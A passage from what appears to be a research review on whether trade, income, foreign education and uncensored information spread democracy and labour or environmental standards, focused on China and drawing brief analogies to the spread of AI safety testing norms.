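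Boix and Stokes also reran the central model from a later book by Przeworski and his colleagues, with its controls for religion, colonial past, growth and other factors. They found that higher income made dictatorships less stable by a small but statistically significant amount. When they extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century to include the first democratizations of Western Europe, the effect became large. Summarizing the work, Boix and Stokes (2005) reported that income had a larger effect on transitions before the Second World War than on the survival of democracies. They added that some dictatorships that had developed without democratizing could be expected to democratize within as little as three years of reaching $12,000 per head. Singapore was close to that income in 1990, and the same party still governs it.

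Przeworski and Limongi suggested that people in rich countries have less reason to fight for sole control, because taking everything adds less to the life of someone already well off. Boix and Stokes also objected that the same reasoning should make a rich country's dictator more willing to hold elections.

Boix and Stokes argue persuasively that the postwar data do not rule out an effect of income on dictatorships. It is less clear how far the nineteenth-century effect carries over to recent autocracies. Przeworski and Limongi found that an extra $1,000 of income per head raised a dictatorship's yearly chance of ending by about 1.1 percentage points in countries that already existed in 1950, but lowered it by 1.9 points in countries that became independent later.

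### Comparing each country with its own past

The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia. A raw comparison counts this as evidence that income affects democracy, although the two countries have differed in many other ways for centuries. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) instead tests whether a country such as Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. It uses country fixed effects, a separate constant for each country that accounts for everything about it that stays the same over the period. Advocates of engagement made this kind of claim about China, that it would become more democratic as it grew richer.

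Their main sample has 945 observations of 150 countries, taken every five years from 1960 to 2000. They predicted each country's Freedom House score for political rights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from its score and the logarithm of its income five years earlier. Without fixed effects, the coefficient on income was 0.072, with a standard error of 0.010. (The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.) Because each gain carries over into later scores, doubling a country's income would eventually raise its score by about 0.17, a third of the gap between Colombia and the United States. With fixed effects, the coefficient fell to 0.010, and doubling income would eventually raise the score by only about 0.01.

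That drop alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard error also rose, to 0.035. The plausible range therefore extends to 0.080 and still includes the original 0.072. Another method in the paper, which corrects the bias from using a country's past score as a predictor, gives firmer evidence. Its estimate is −0.129 with a standard error of 0.076, so the plausible range extends only to about 0.02.

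Acemoglu and colleagues also looked for changes in income that were unrelated to domestic politics. They used a country's past savings rates and, separately, growth among its trading partners, which tends to raise its own income. Neither method showed that higher income leads to more democracy. The trading-partner result matters for engagement because it suggests that getting richer through trade does not by itself liberalize a country. They conceded that neither method was perfect, since trading partners might influence a country's politics directly.

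Acemoglu and colleagues also found no link between economic growth and democratization over the whole twentieth century, in a smaller sample of 37 countries. A link does appear over the past 500 years. Most societies were undemocratic and about equally poor in 1500, and those that have since grown fastest are also the most democratic today. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that critical junctures, such as European colonization, set countries on different paths that shaped both their economies and their politics. They support this explanation by showing that the 500-year link weakens considerably after controlling for religion, the date of independence and early limits on rulers' power.

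Fixed effects discard all lasting differences between countries and leave only the changes within each one. So if income affects democracy over generations, as Inglehart and Welzel believe, forty years of data may not be enough to show it. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledged that income might have a causal effect over much longer periods, though they thought the lack of any link over a century counted against this.

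A single worldwide average may also hide differences between countries. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, repeated the analysis but let the effect of income vary between countries. They found significant effects that differed between former colonies and other countries, and among the former colonies.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman has offered a way to reconcile these results. He found that higher income is associated with more democratic government, but mostly after ten to twenty years, because countries usually democratise only after the incumbent leader has fallen from power. In the short run, growth helps the incumbent stay. Przeworski and Limongi's counts fit this last point, since dictatorships whose economies had just shrunk or stood still ended at a rate of 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 1.8 per cent for those that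 were growing.

On this account, Xi Jinping's long tenure delays any effect that China's wealth might have on its politics. But China changed leaders in 2012, when its income was at about Rowen's threshold, and the party has tightened its control since then. A change of leader may matter only if the ruling party does not manage it.

Higher income probably makes an autocracy somewhat more likely to democratize, but the effect is slow, differs between countries and is hard to detect in data from after 1950. The research is therefore of little use for forecasting, and it does not imply that a country will liberalize at a particular income.

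### Trade with established democracies

Engagement might work even if income does not, through contact with democracies. The strongest statistical evidence for this comes from Tabellini and Magistretti (2025), in *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy*. They studied 116 countries between 1960 and 2015, at five-year intervals, and measured democracy by the Polity2 score, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. Their equation is:

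yᵢₜ = γᵢ + λₜ + β₁ log(Dᵢₜ) + β₂ log(Aᵢₜ) + Wᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the Polity2 score of country i in year t. D is its trade with democracies as a share of its output, and A is its trade with autocracies. γ is a fixed effect for each country, and λ captures whatever affected all countries in a given year. W controls for recent waves of democratization in the country's region, and ε is the error. If trade with democracies makes a country more democratic, β₁ will be positive.

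A simple estimate of β₁ could be too high or too low. Countries that liberalize their politics often open their economies at about the same time, which would make the effect of trade look larger than it is. Autocracies also tend to specialize in goods they sell to democracies, which would hide some of the effect. Tabellini and Magistretti therefore needed an instrument, something that changes a country's trade but has no other connection with its politics.

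They used the growth of air freight. In 2004, shipping goods by air cost a tenth of what it did in 1955, while sea freight became cheaper much more slowly. This helped some pairs of countries far more than others. Cheap air freight made little difference to trade between Japan and China, which are about as far apart by air as by sea, but a large difference to trade between Japan and France, which are much closer by air.

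Tabellini and Magistretti first estimated how strongly air and sea distance affected trade in each five-year period. The effect of air distance grew over time, while the effect of sea distance stayed roughly flat. They then used these estimates, along with geography and the early trade between each pair of countries, to predict how much every country would trade with democracies and with autocracies. Finally, they estimated how the part of actual trade explained by these predictions affected democracy. Governments don't choose where their countries are located, so a dictator's political plans cannot explain the predicted trade.

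The estimate of β₁, the coefficient on the logarithm of trade with democracies, is 4.98, with a standard error of 2.11. Tabellini and Magistretti calculate from this that a country gains about 4 points on the Polity2 scale, the gap between Malaysia and Canada in 2010, when its trade with democracies rises by 80 per cent over five years. But they treat 80 per cent as a rise of 0.8 in the logarithm, which means that trade multiplies by about 2.2. For an actual rise of 80 per cent, the gain is about 2.9 points, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 5.4. Trade with autocracies had no detectable effect.

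The gain occurs only in countries that were autocracies when they entered the sample. The estimate is 6.5 for those 60 countries, but negative and very imprecise for the 56 that were already democracies.

Tabellini and Magistretti's result changes little across many checks, including leaving out the European Union or the former Soviet republics, using Freedom House scores instead of Polity2, and allowing countries with different starting points to follow different trends. But the estimate is about four times as large as the one they get without the instrument, which they attribute partly to the kinds of countries and goods that air freight affects most. The instrument is also only moderately strong, so the estimate could be unreliable. After the first large rise in predicted trade, they find that countries' scores rose by about 1.7 points within ten to fifteen years and by more than 2 points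 after 25 years, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

### Which trade matters

The effect comes from imports. Among countries that began as autocracies, the estimate is 6.5 for imports from democracies, while the estimate for exports to them is −1.7 and not significant. These results fit poorly with the idea that businesspeople in autocracies learn the rule of law by selling to democracies. Exporters may still adopt their customers' labour or environmental standards, but that need not change how the country is governed.

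To find out which partners matter, Tabellini and Magistretti repeatedly split each country's democratic partners into two halves and estimated the effect of trade with each half:

| How they ranked the partners | Effect of trade with the upper half | Effect of trade with the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Past experience of democracy | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Economic growth | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Government spending | 4.8 | 0.5 |
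| Cultural similarity | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Price per unit of their exports | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Share of the country's trade in consumer goods | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Share of the country's trade in cultural goods | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The measure of cultural similarity, the genetic closeness of the two populations, is rough. All the estimates for the upper half are statistically significant, at least at the loosest conventional level, and none for the lower half are. But that alone does not establish that the two halves differ. For cultural goods, such as films and musical instruments, the two estimates are well within each other's margin of error.

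Tabellini and Magistretti infer that people in autocracies see good products from successful democracies and come to think better of democracy. They also tested other explanations. Controlling for income barely changed the result, and trade with democracies was associated with less schooling, so the wealth and education that modernization theory stresses do not explain the effect. They found no link between the trade that air freight explains and migration, study abroad, foreign investment or the translation of books. However, some of these data are patchy, and Tabellini and Magistretti treat trade in goods as a proxy for wider exchange.

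### How the average can hold while China did not change

China supplies only 12 of the 1,192 observations and has little influence on the estimate, which is still 4.6 without it. The instrument predicts little growth in China's trade with democracies, so most of the actual growth had other causes, such as the country's own reforms and its entry to the WTO. The estimate describes countries whose trade with democracies grew because air freight became cheaper, mostly in Eastern Europe, Africa, South East Asia and the Middle East.

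The sample also counts every country equally, however large. The Comoros supply nine observations, almost as many as China. If a small autocracy is easier to influence than a large one, the average will overstate trade's effect on a great power. None of the studies tests this, but it is plausible, because imports are usually a smaller part of a large economy and a large state can fund its own media, universities and censorship.

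China seems to have been a poor candidate for this effect. Its opening relied heavily on exports, which show no effect, and many of its imports were factory components and raw materials that consumers never see. The estimated effect is stronger for imports from democracies that grow fast and are culturally similar to the importing country. China was growing much faster than most of its democratic customers, and the United States and Europe are culturally distant from it. The Communist Party also controls the news through which people learn about foreign countries, so it could claim credit for rising living standards. Tabellini and Magistretti note that growth in many Western democracies has slowed since the early 2000s while China has emerged as a rival model. They leave open whether trade with China has slowed democratization elsewhere.

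Even taken at face value, the estimate did not imply that trade would make China a democracy. China's Polity2 score has been −7 since the late 1970s. If a country's trade with democracies tripled as a share of its output, the main estimate implies that its score would rise by about 5.5 points. That would take China to about −1.5, which is still an autocracy. The larger estimate for countries that began as autocracies would bring it to roughly zero.

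China is a weak test of trade's average effect on democracy because countries vary so much. Among the countries that began as autocracies, the standard deviation of Polity2 scores is 6.4 points, though part of that reflects lasting differences between them. Many things besides trade affect a country's score, and an average gain of a few points is compatible with many countries gaining nothing and some becoming less democratic. China's record is evidence against the claim that trade reliably liberalizes autocracies, but not against the claim that it does so on average. The average is also a poor guide to how trade will affect a country as large, export-driven and tightly controlled as China.

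### What panels leave out about motives

A Polity2 score describes institutions, such as how a country chooses its leaders and what limits their power. A score may rise because rulers came to believe in elections, because citizens forced elections on them, or because they wanted aid or respect abroad. The coefficient is the same in each case. Tabellini and Magistretti found no evidence that pressure from established democracies or new trade agreements explain their result, which makes some self-interested motives less likely but does not show that anyone's values changed.

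Tabellini and Magistretti's most direct evidence on values is a survey analysis in an earlier, longer version of their paper (2022). It compared people of different ages within the same country and survey year. Those who grew up while their country was trading more with democracies expressed more support for democracy when interviewed later. This is evidence that attitudes changed and that the change lasted into adulthood. But it concerns citizens rather than rulers, and Welzel's warning about stated support for democracy also applies.

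The equation is also symmetric, so a fall in trade would lower a country's score by as much as an equal rise would increase it. Tabellini and Magistretti trace gains over 25 years after a rise in trade, but they do not follow countries after a loss of it, so their results cannot separate compliance from a change of values. A better test would look at countries that became more democratic as their trade with democracies grew, then lost that trade, and check whether they kept their elections.

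## Surveys of values and experiments on individuals

Engagement could change a country's people without changing its government. Surveys that repeat the same questions over decades can show whether countries' values are becoming more alike, but not why, because a country's trade, income, schools and politics all change at once. To find a cause, researchers compare similar people, only some of whom had contact with new ideas. Several of these comparisons involve Chinese students, whose views became more liberal in some cases and less liberal in others.

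### Whether national values have converged

If integration made values more alike, the differences between countries should have shrunk since the 1980s. Jackson and Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) with the World Values Survey, which Inglehart and Welzel also used. They analyzed 406,185 respondents surveyed between 1981 and 2022 in the 76 countries that took part at least twice, using the 40 values questions included in all seven rounds. Some are about which qualities children should learn, and others are about whether acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified. The researchers put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers by country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each round.

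The differences grew on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first and last rounds, the standard deviation rose by 141 per cent on the question of whether homosexuality can be justified, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on the importance of obedience in children. These questions measure support for personal freedom over the demands of the group, as Inglehart and Welzel's self-expression scale partly does. Answers to questions closely tied to religion and tradition did not diverge significantly more than answers to other questions.

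Most of the widening came from change in the West. On the seven questions that diverged most, average answers in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more liberal, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Jackson and Medvedev give two pairs of countries as examples:

| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children | Australia | 39% | 18% |
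| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce can be justified (0 to 1) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality can be justified (0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Responsibility is an important quality in children | Canada | 53% | 47% |
| | Hong Kong | 19% | 52% |

The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from each country's first and latest surveys, and those for Canada and Hong Kong from about 2000 and 2020. Income per head was similar in Canada and Hong Kong throughout, and doubled from about $25,000 to $50,000. People in Hong Kong became more accepting of homosexuality, but Canadians changed faster, and the gap between them grew by half. Hong Kong therefore became more liberal on this question without becoming more like Canada. Advocates of engagement often predicted both changes without distinguishing between them.

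The same distinction helps reconcile Jackson and Medvedev's findings with earlier research. They cite Kaasa and Minkov, who compared 18 countries in the 1990s and 2010s and found a general shift towards the culture of rich Western countries. Average values can shift in one direction while the differences between countries grow. The divergence is also consistent with the near-perfect correlation that Inglehart and Welzel found between successive rounds of the survey. A correlation shows whether countries keep their relative positions, and it would stay the same if every gap between them doubled.

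The large percentages probably overstate the divergence, because more countries joined the survey over time. Jackson and Medvedev's analysis of which countries resemble each other included 11 countries from the first round and 52 from the last. To account for this, they also followed a fixed group of 33 countries through the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Among these, the average distance from the world median over all 40 questions rose only slightly, by about 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, between the 1990s and the 2000s, and did not change significantly after that.

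The slowing has two possible explanations. Western countries may have changed first, in which case the gap would eventually close as other countries caught up. Or the two groups may have settled into lasting differences, and the gap would level off without closing. Jackson and Medvedev lean towards the second explanation because richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. If values change mainly between generations, forty years of data is too short a period to show which explanation is right.

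Jackson and Medvedev found that a standard index of globalization did not predict how far a country's values lay from the world median. This is only an indirect test, because a country could move towards its main trading partners and away from the median at the same time. But they also found that neighbouring countries increasingly resemble one another. The link between geographic distance and values roughly doubled in strength, from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. Other researchers they cite found that members of the European Union had grown more alike in their values while diverging from Central Asia. The European Union has common laws, a common court and free movement of people, which is much deeper integration than the United States offered China.

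### Honest answers in China

Jackson and Medvedev name China among the countries whose people have come to agree more with each other while their values became less like those of the rest of the world. In the 1999–2001 surveys, Chinese respondents valued self-expression more than Inglehart and Welzel's formula predicted. Both findings can be true, because the formula predicted a very low score, and a population can exceed it and still be far from the Western average.

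Another problem with surveys in China is that respondents may fear that the authorities will see their answers. Early in 2020, the Stanford political scientists Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu and their colleagues put the same questions to more than 300 first-year Chinese students at 62 American universities and 500 first-year students at three leading universities in China. The students in America were less nationalistic, more liberal and less supportive of the Chinese regime. Pan and Xu wrote in Good Authority that they thought the gap reflected real differences of opinion, but they warned that students in China may have felt pressure to give safe answers.

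Fear probably distorts Chinese survey answers about the Communist Party more than answers about divorce or raising children, so the survey evidence on social values is more trustworthy than the evidence on support for the regime.

Censorship also affects people who answer honestly, because it limits what they know. Someone who has read only approved news may sincerely think that the government is doing well. An experiment can show what that person would think after reading other news, which a survey cannot do.

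### Uncensored news and new textbooks

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, according to Quartz. They gave some students free access to the uncensored internet, and gave some of those students temporary incentives to read a blocked foreign news site.

Free access by itself did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Students who received incentives did read it, and they kept reading after the incentives ended. Their knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans also changed lastingly. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, reports that students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42.4 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong,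 13.7 per cent more likely to know about foreign protests such as the Arab Spring, and 64 per cent more likely to consider studying abroad. They were also more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

These are relative increases, which can sound large when few people start out knowing or wanting something. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, reports that access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. This is a respectable effect for a temporary programme, though most of the students would still have held views within the ordinary range for their university.

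It is less clear that their values changed. A student who learns that the economy is weaker than the news suggested may lose confidence in the government but still want the same things as before. Still, the students kept reading after the reward ended, which meets part of the test for persuasion.

Chen and Yang also found that the information spread only a little from one student to another. They put this result and the low demand for uncensored news into a simple model, and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained access to the open internet. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long treated censorship as a matter of supply but that demand matters too, and said, "We need to tell people where to look."

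The Chinese state reaches a much larger audience with its own account. Between 2004 and 2010 it introduced new school textbooks explicitly intended to shape young people's ideology, and different provinces adopted them in different years. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this staggered timing to measure the effect, surveying 2,000 students at Peking University, one of the most selective in the country. Some had used the new books and some the old ones, depending on their province and the year they started.

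Cantoni and colleagues could then compare students from the same province who had started before and after the books changed, and check whether the difference was larger than between the same age groups in provinces that had not changed their books. This removes the effects of anything that influenced a whole age group across China, and of any lasting difference between provinces. They also read the government's documents to find out what it wanted students to believe.

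The reform often succeeded in changing students' attitudes. Those who had used the new textbooks had a higher opinion of China's system of government, held different views on democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed.

Self-censorship is less of a problem in both studies than in an ordinary survey. If all the students hide their doubts to about the same extent, the hiding cancels out when researchers compare two groups. This fails if the treatment changes what students are willing to say, as textbooks might, because they also teach students which answers the authorities expect. The mixed evidence on behaviour is consistent with some students having learned the answers without adopting the beliefs, but even sincere attitudes often fail to predict behaviour.

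White and Muthukrishna, cited by Jackson and Medvedev, found that better educated people around the world tend to be culturally closer to Americans. The textbook reform suggests that this depends on what schools teach. A government that writes the curriculum can use schooling to counter the democratic effect that Lipset expected. It also reaches every pupil for years, whereas Chen and Yang had to offer students incentives before they would read the foreign news.

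### Studying in a democracy

Students who go abroad leave their government's classrooms and, to a large extent, its censorship. Western governments have long funded foreign students partly in the hope that they would take democratic ideas home. In *Democracy and Foreign Education*, Spilimbergo (2009) tested whether they do, using data on foreign students that start in the 1950s and cover nearly every country.

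For each country and year, he calculated the average level of democracy in the countries where its students studied. A country that sent 80 per cent of its students to full democracies and the rest to full dictatorships would score 0.8. He then tested whether this score and the number of students abroad predicted democracy at home five years later, using fixed effects for each country, as Acemoglu and colleagues did for income. He found that foreign-educated people promote democracy at home, but only if they studied in democratic countries.

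In one analysis in the paper's appendix, Spilimbergo counted students in democracies and students in dictatorships separately. For each additional student in a democracy per thousand inhabitants, a country's Polity2 score was 0.029 higher five years later on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.017. That is about 0.6 points on the usual scale. Even taken at face value, the estimate implies that sending 1.4 million more Chinese students to democracies, about one per thousand inhabitants, would barely change China's score of −7.

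Spilimbergo's result may not hold for China, because the effect of student numbers appears mainly in small countries. Among countries with more than 2 million people, the number of students sent to democracies had no detectable effect on any of his three measures of democracy, though the level of democracy in the host countries still predicted democracy at home. If returning students were the cause, one would expect their number to matter too. Perhaps countries that draw closer to the West start sending students there and later democratize for other reasons.

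Spilimbergo considered a related possibility, that students choose democracies because they expect their own country to become one. In an earlier draft, *Foreign Students and Democracy* (2006), he observed that Chilean students began going to more democratic countries about five years before Chile's dictatorship ended. But across all countries, democracy at home was a poor predictor of where students went on two of his three measures, and only a weak one on the third. This makes reverse causation less likely, though it does not rule out a change in alliances that affects both democracy at home and where students go.

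The link is also weaker in recent decades. In data from after 1985, neither the students' destinations nor the number sent to democracies had a significant effect on two of the three measures. In both the earlier and later periods, the standard check on whether his statistical method is valid fails for every measure. So the study offers moderate evidence that foreign education helped some small countries to democratize before the 1990s, but very little evidence about what it does to a large autocracy now.

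What students learn abroad also depends on how people there treat them. Fan, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Discrimination Increases Chinese Overseas Students' Support for Authoritarian Rule*, with an experiment inside the survey of Chinese first-year students in the United States. They randomly divided the students into three groups, all of which read about Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who died of Covid-19 after the authorities silenced him for speaking out about it. The first group read a Chinese article and ten comments from Chinese social media that criticized the government. The second read an American article and ten critical comments from American social media. The third read an American article with five critical comments and five racist ones that blamed Chinese people for the virus.

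Students who read the racist comments were more likely than the first group to say that China's political system suits China and that nothing about it needs to change. Students who read only the critical American comments were no more supportive of the system than the first group, so foreign criticism of the government did not backfire. Support for authoritarian rule rose most among the students who least supported nationalistic policies. Pan and Xu attribute the increase mainly to anger. The racist comments did not lower students' opinion of the American political system.

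The experiment had only about a hundred students in each group, and Fan and colleagues measured opinions right after the reading. In an interview with Ye, Tan and Lietzow, *The Changing Political Views of Chinese Students in the U.S.*, Xu said that these students' opinions change quite easily. The effects of a few insults or a good year abroad may therefore fade. Xu added that a student can be both politically liberal and strongly nationalistic, wanting democracy for China while defending its interests against the United States.

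The gap between the students in America and those in China is weak evidence that living in America made anyone more liberal. The students in America were in their first year and had been there for only a few months. Much of the gap probably existed before they left, since young people who already like the United States are more likely to study there.

### From students to leaders

Contact changed students' opinions when they had a reason to seek out new information, but it made their views less liberal when people insulted them for being Chinese. Trade does not ensure that people are curious or that foreigners treat them decently, so a government that relies on trade to spread its values leaves much to chance. Even when contact does change students' views, several things can keep that change from reaching the country's leaders.

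The students whose views change most may leave. The students Chen and Yang studied became more likely to plan to study abroad, and many Chinese students who went abroad in the past did not return. Spilimbergo's 2006 draft cites estimates that 53 per cent of foreign graduates stayed in the United States, or 39 per cent excluding China and India, which had by far the highest rates. He suggested that graduates from small countries have more reason to go home because one person can make a difference there. Emigrants can still spread ideas through family and friends, but critics who leave are no longer in the offices and universities where they might have had influence.

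Those who stay or return have to rise through the Communist Party, which chooses whom to promote. Officials with liberal views have good reason to hide them, and decades of doing so may affect their own views more than the party's. Rising to the top also takes a long time. China's top leaders are mostly in their sixties, and someone who was 20 when Chen and Yang published their results will not turn 60 until 2059.

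Foreign education has not reliably made those who did gain power liberal. Spilimbergo's appendix lists where the leaders of 1990 had studied. Deng Xiaoping studied in France and Russia, Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire in Belgium, and Hastings Banda of Malawi in the United States and Britain. All three ran autocracies. Pol Pot, whose regime killed well over a million Cambodians, had studied in Paris. Spilimbergo's claim concerns averages, and many democratic leaders studied abroad too. But education is only one influence on how a leader governs, and the wish to stay in power is often a stronger one.

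Opinions can also change widely without anyone acting on them. Citizens who privately want reform may each believe they are in the minority, particularly when censorship hides how many others agree. The slow spread of information between Chen and Yang's students makes this mistake more likely. Nathan treated widespread discontent as only one of the conditions for a transition in China.

An AI company is much smaller than a ruling party, and its researchers work close to the people who decide when to release a model. A researcher who becomes convinced abroad that dangerous-capability tests matter could influence a decision within months. That researcher would still need managers willing to spend time and money on testing, and a government that does not order the company to go faster.

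## How labour, environmental and minority-rights standards spread between countries

Standards for car exhausts, factory work and the treatment of minorities are more like an AI safety norm than support for democracy is, because they govern what companies and governments do, and outsiders can sometimes check compliance. A company can also change how it makes its products without anyone changing their politics. Countries have often adopted such standards from abroad, either because their exporters needed to meet them or because an international organization made them a condition of membership.

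### Selling to a strict market

In *Trading up*, Vogel (1995) coined the term "California effect" for the way one large market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere. California had tight limits on car exhaust and a very large car market. Carmakers in other places had to meet the limits to sell there, and because one production line is cheaper than two, they often built cleaner cars for everyone.

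Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, retell Vogel's account of how strict limits on car emissions reached Europe. By the 1980s German carmakers had adapted to the American rules, and they made half of their American sales in California. Having paid for cleaner engines, they did not want to compete at home with imports whose makers had not. They joined Germany's environmental movement in lobbying for strict limits there and in the rest of the European Community. Protecting their investment was reason enough to do so, even if they did not share the environmentalists' concern for clean air. Other European carmakers that wanted to sell in Germany then had to follow.

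The legal scholar Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls the same process the "Brussels effect" when the European Union (EU) makes the rule. She sets five conditions for it:

- The market must be large compared with what the exporter can sell elsewhere.
- The regulator must have the expertise and legal power to shut out companies that break its rules.
- The rules must be the strictest on offer.
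- They must apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. Financial trading, by contrast, can move to another country.
- The exporter must find it impossible or too expensive to treat different countries differently.

The last condition can hold for several reasons. Dow Chemical found it cheaper to make all its production comply with the EU's chemicals law. When the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the companies had to abandon the merger everywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it, because they could not merge in the United States alone.

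The Brussels effect fails when companies sell little in the EU or can easily apply different standards in different places. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had almost no influence on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in the EU, but it did change the practices of Korean and Japanese carmakers. Film distributors use region codes to sell different DVDs in different places. A company can also give its European workers the hours and holidays that EU law requires and offer workers in its home country much less generous terms.

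Bradford stresses that companies usually adjust reluctantly and would often prefer a different rule. Because they adjust out of self-interest, they should stop if the market shrinks or if making separate versions of the product becomes cheap. She expects technology companies, for example, to look for ways to separate their services by region. Her evidence consists of examples, which show that the process happens but not how often.

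### Labour rights in law and in the workplace

A standard for a product, such as an exhaust limit, is much easier to enforce abroad than a standard for how a company makes it. An inspector can test a car at the border, but cannot tell from a shirt whether the factory sacked workers for joining a union. WTO rules also generally forbid countries to refuse imports because of how they were made, with a few exceptions such as goods made by prison labour. If trade spreads standards for how goods are made, it probably does so through companies that put pressure on their suppliers because they fear for their own reputations.

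Greenhill and colleagues tested this on 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. They used data on 37 kinds of violations of workers' collective rights, which researchers had coded from reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and an international trade union federation. From these data they gave each country two scores per year, with higher scores meaning more respect for workers' rights. The law score, from 0 to 28.5, reflects legal restrictions such as a ban on strikes in certain industries. The practice score, from 0 to 27.5, reflects events such as violence against union leaders. The two scores are only weakly correlated (0.27).

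They then calculated the average score of each country's customers, weighted by how much each one buys:

customers' scoreᵢ = Σⱼ (scoreⱼ × exportsᵢⱼ) / total exportsᵢ

A country that sends 60 per cent of its exports to a country scoring 25 and the rest to one scoring 15 has a customers' score of 21. Greenhill and colleagues tested whether the customers' score predicted the exporter's own score one, two or three years later, controlling for the exporter's previous score, income, population, level of democracy and other factors. The table shows the change in the exporter's score for each one-point rise in its customers' score, with standard errors in brackets.

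| Delay | Exporter's law | Exporter's practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20 (0.06) | 0.08 (0.06) |
| 2 years | 0.24 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.05) |
| 3 years | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.13 (0.06) |

In 2002 the countries that bought Thailand's exports had an average law score of 22.0, while those that bought Mauritius's averaged 25.6. According to the three-year estimate, a difference of that size changes the exporter's own law score by about one point, a little under half a standard deviation. The effect on practice is less than half as large and is statistically significant only after three years. It disappears when Greenhill and colleagues control for whatever affected all countries in a given year, or for cultural ties and membership of international organizations. The effect on law remains with either set of controls. The total amount a country traded had no detectable effect on either score.

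Importers might choose countries that already treat workers well. To address this, Greenhill and colleagues replaced actual exports with exports predicted from distance, size, language and colonial history, and the results barely changed. Most of the variation is between countries rather than within a country over time, a weakness they could not remove. With country fixed effects, the link appears only if they drop income and population from the model. A positive coefficient would also appear if exporters lowered their standards to match lax customers. Greenhill and colleagues think this unlikely for laws, since governments rarely rewrite them to be less generous, but average scores for both law and practice fell slightly over the period.

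Bradford finds that companies often follow EU rules worldwide even when their own governments do not change the law, but Greenhill and colleagues find that governments pass labour laws that employers do not follow. The difference probably comes from what foreign buyers can check. A buyer of chemicals can check the chemicals, whereas a buyer concerned about labour rights can read a country's laws more easily than it can monitor its factories.

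Trade agreements show a similar gap between law and practice. Countries in agreements that made trade benefits conditional on human rights had better labour laws within a year or two, but their practice was not detectably better. Countries whose agreements mentioned human rights without attaching conditions had somewhat worse practice a year later. Greenhill and colleagues suggest that abusive governments may prefer to sign unenforceable promises.

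Labour practices improved in Cambodia, where ILO monitors could inspect the factories. Between 1999 and 2004, the United States let Cambodia sell it more textiles in return for enforcing Cambodian labour law. Cambodia had a lot to lose because clothing and textiles brought in 80 per cent of its export earnings. Compliance was incomplete, but studies cited by Greenhill and colleagues found that factories largely respected workers' rights.

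### Environmental certificates

ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. It requires procedures for identifying and reducing those effects but does not set limits on pollution. The International Organization for Standardization launched it in 1996. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* reports that more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries held certificates by the end of 2009.

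In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) studied 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encourages companies to adopt ISO 14001 if their country's main export markets have adopted it. Greenhill and colleagues describe the link as strong, even with controls for other domestic and international influences. Certificates are well suited to spreading through trade because a foreign buyer can ask for one without visiting the plant.

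The certificate's effects are less clear. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash) studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that those that joined ISO 14001 complied better with government regulations. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) compared countries and found that ISO 14001's effectiveness depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) reviewed the wider research and concluded that private environmental codes typically do little or nothing to improve a company's environmental performance.

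Greenhill and colleagues cite a study that found little evidence that Rugmark, a label meant to keep child labour out of Indian carpets, significantly affected labour practices. One reason may be that the audited companies hired and paid their own auditors, which gave them an incentive to choose lenient ones. AI developers that commission outside tests of their own models have the same incentive.

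Later tests of trading up in government regulation have given mixed results. Perkins and Neumayer describe four studies of the same 24 mostly European countries. Two found only ambiguous evidence that trade makes environmental policies more alike, and the other two found no positive link between trade and the adoption or strictness of these policies. Perkins and Neumayer object that such studies measured trade in general, so a country's textile exports would count as a reason to tighten its rules on cars.

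Perkins and Neumayer's own test used only trade and investment in the car industry, across a large sample of developing countries. Countries that exported cars and parts to places with stricter exhaust limits tended to have stricter limits, and foreign investment in their car industries also made strict limits more likely. But the car industry is an easy case for the theory, as they acknowledge, because exhaust limits are product standards, the industry trades heavily across borders, and carmakers save money by building one version.

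### Persuasion alone and conditional membership

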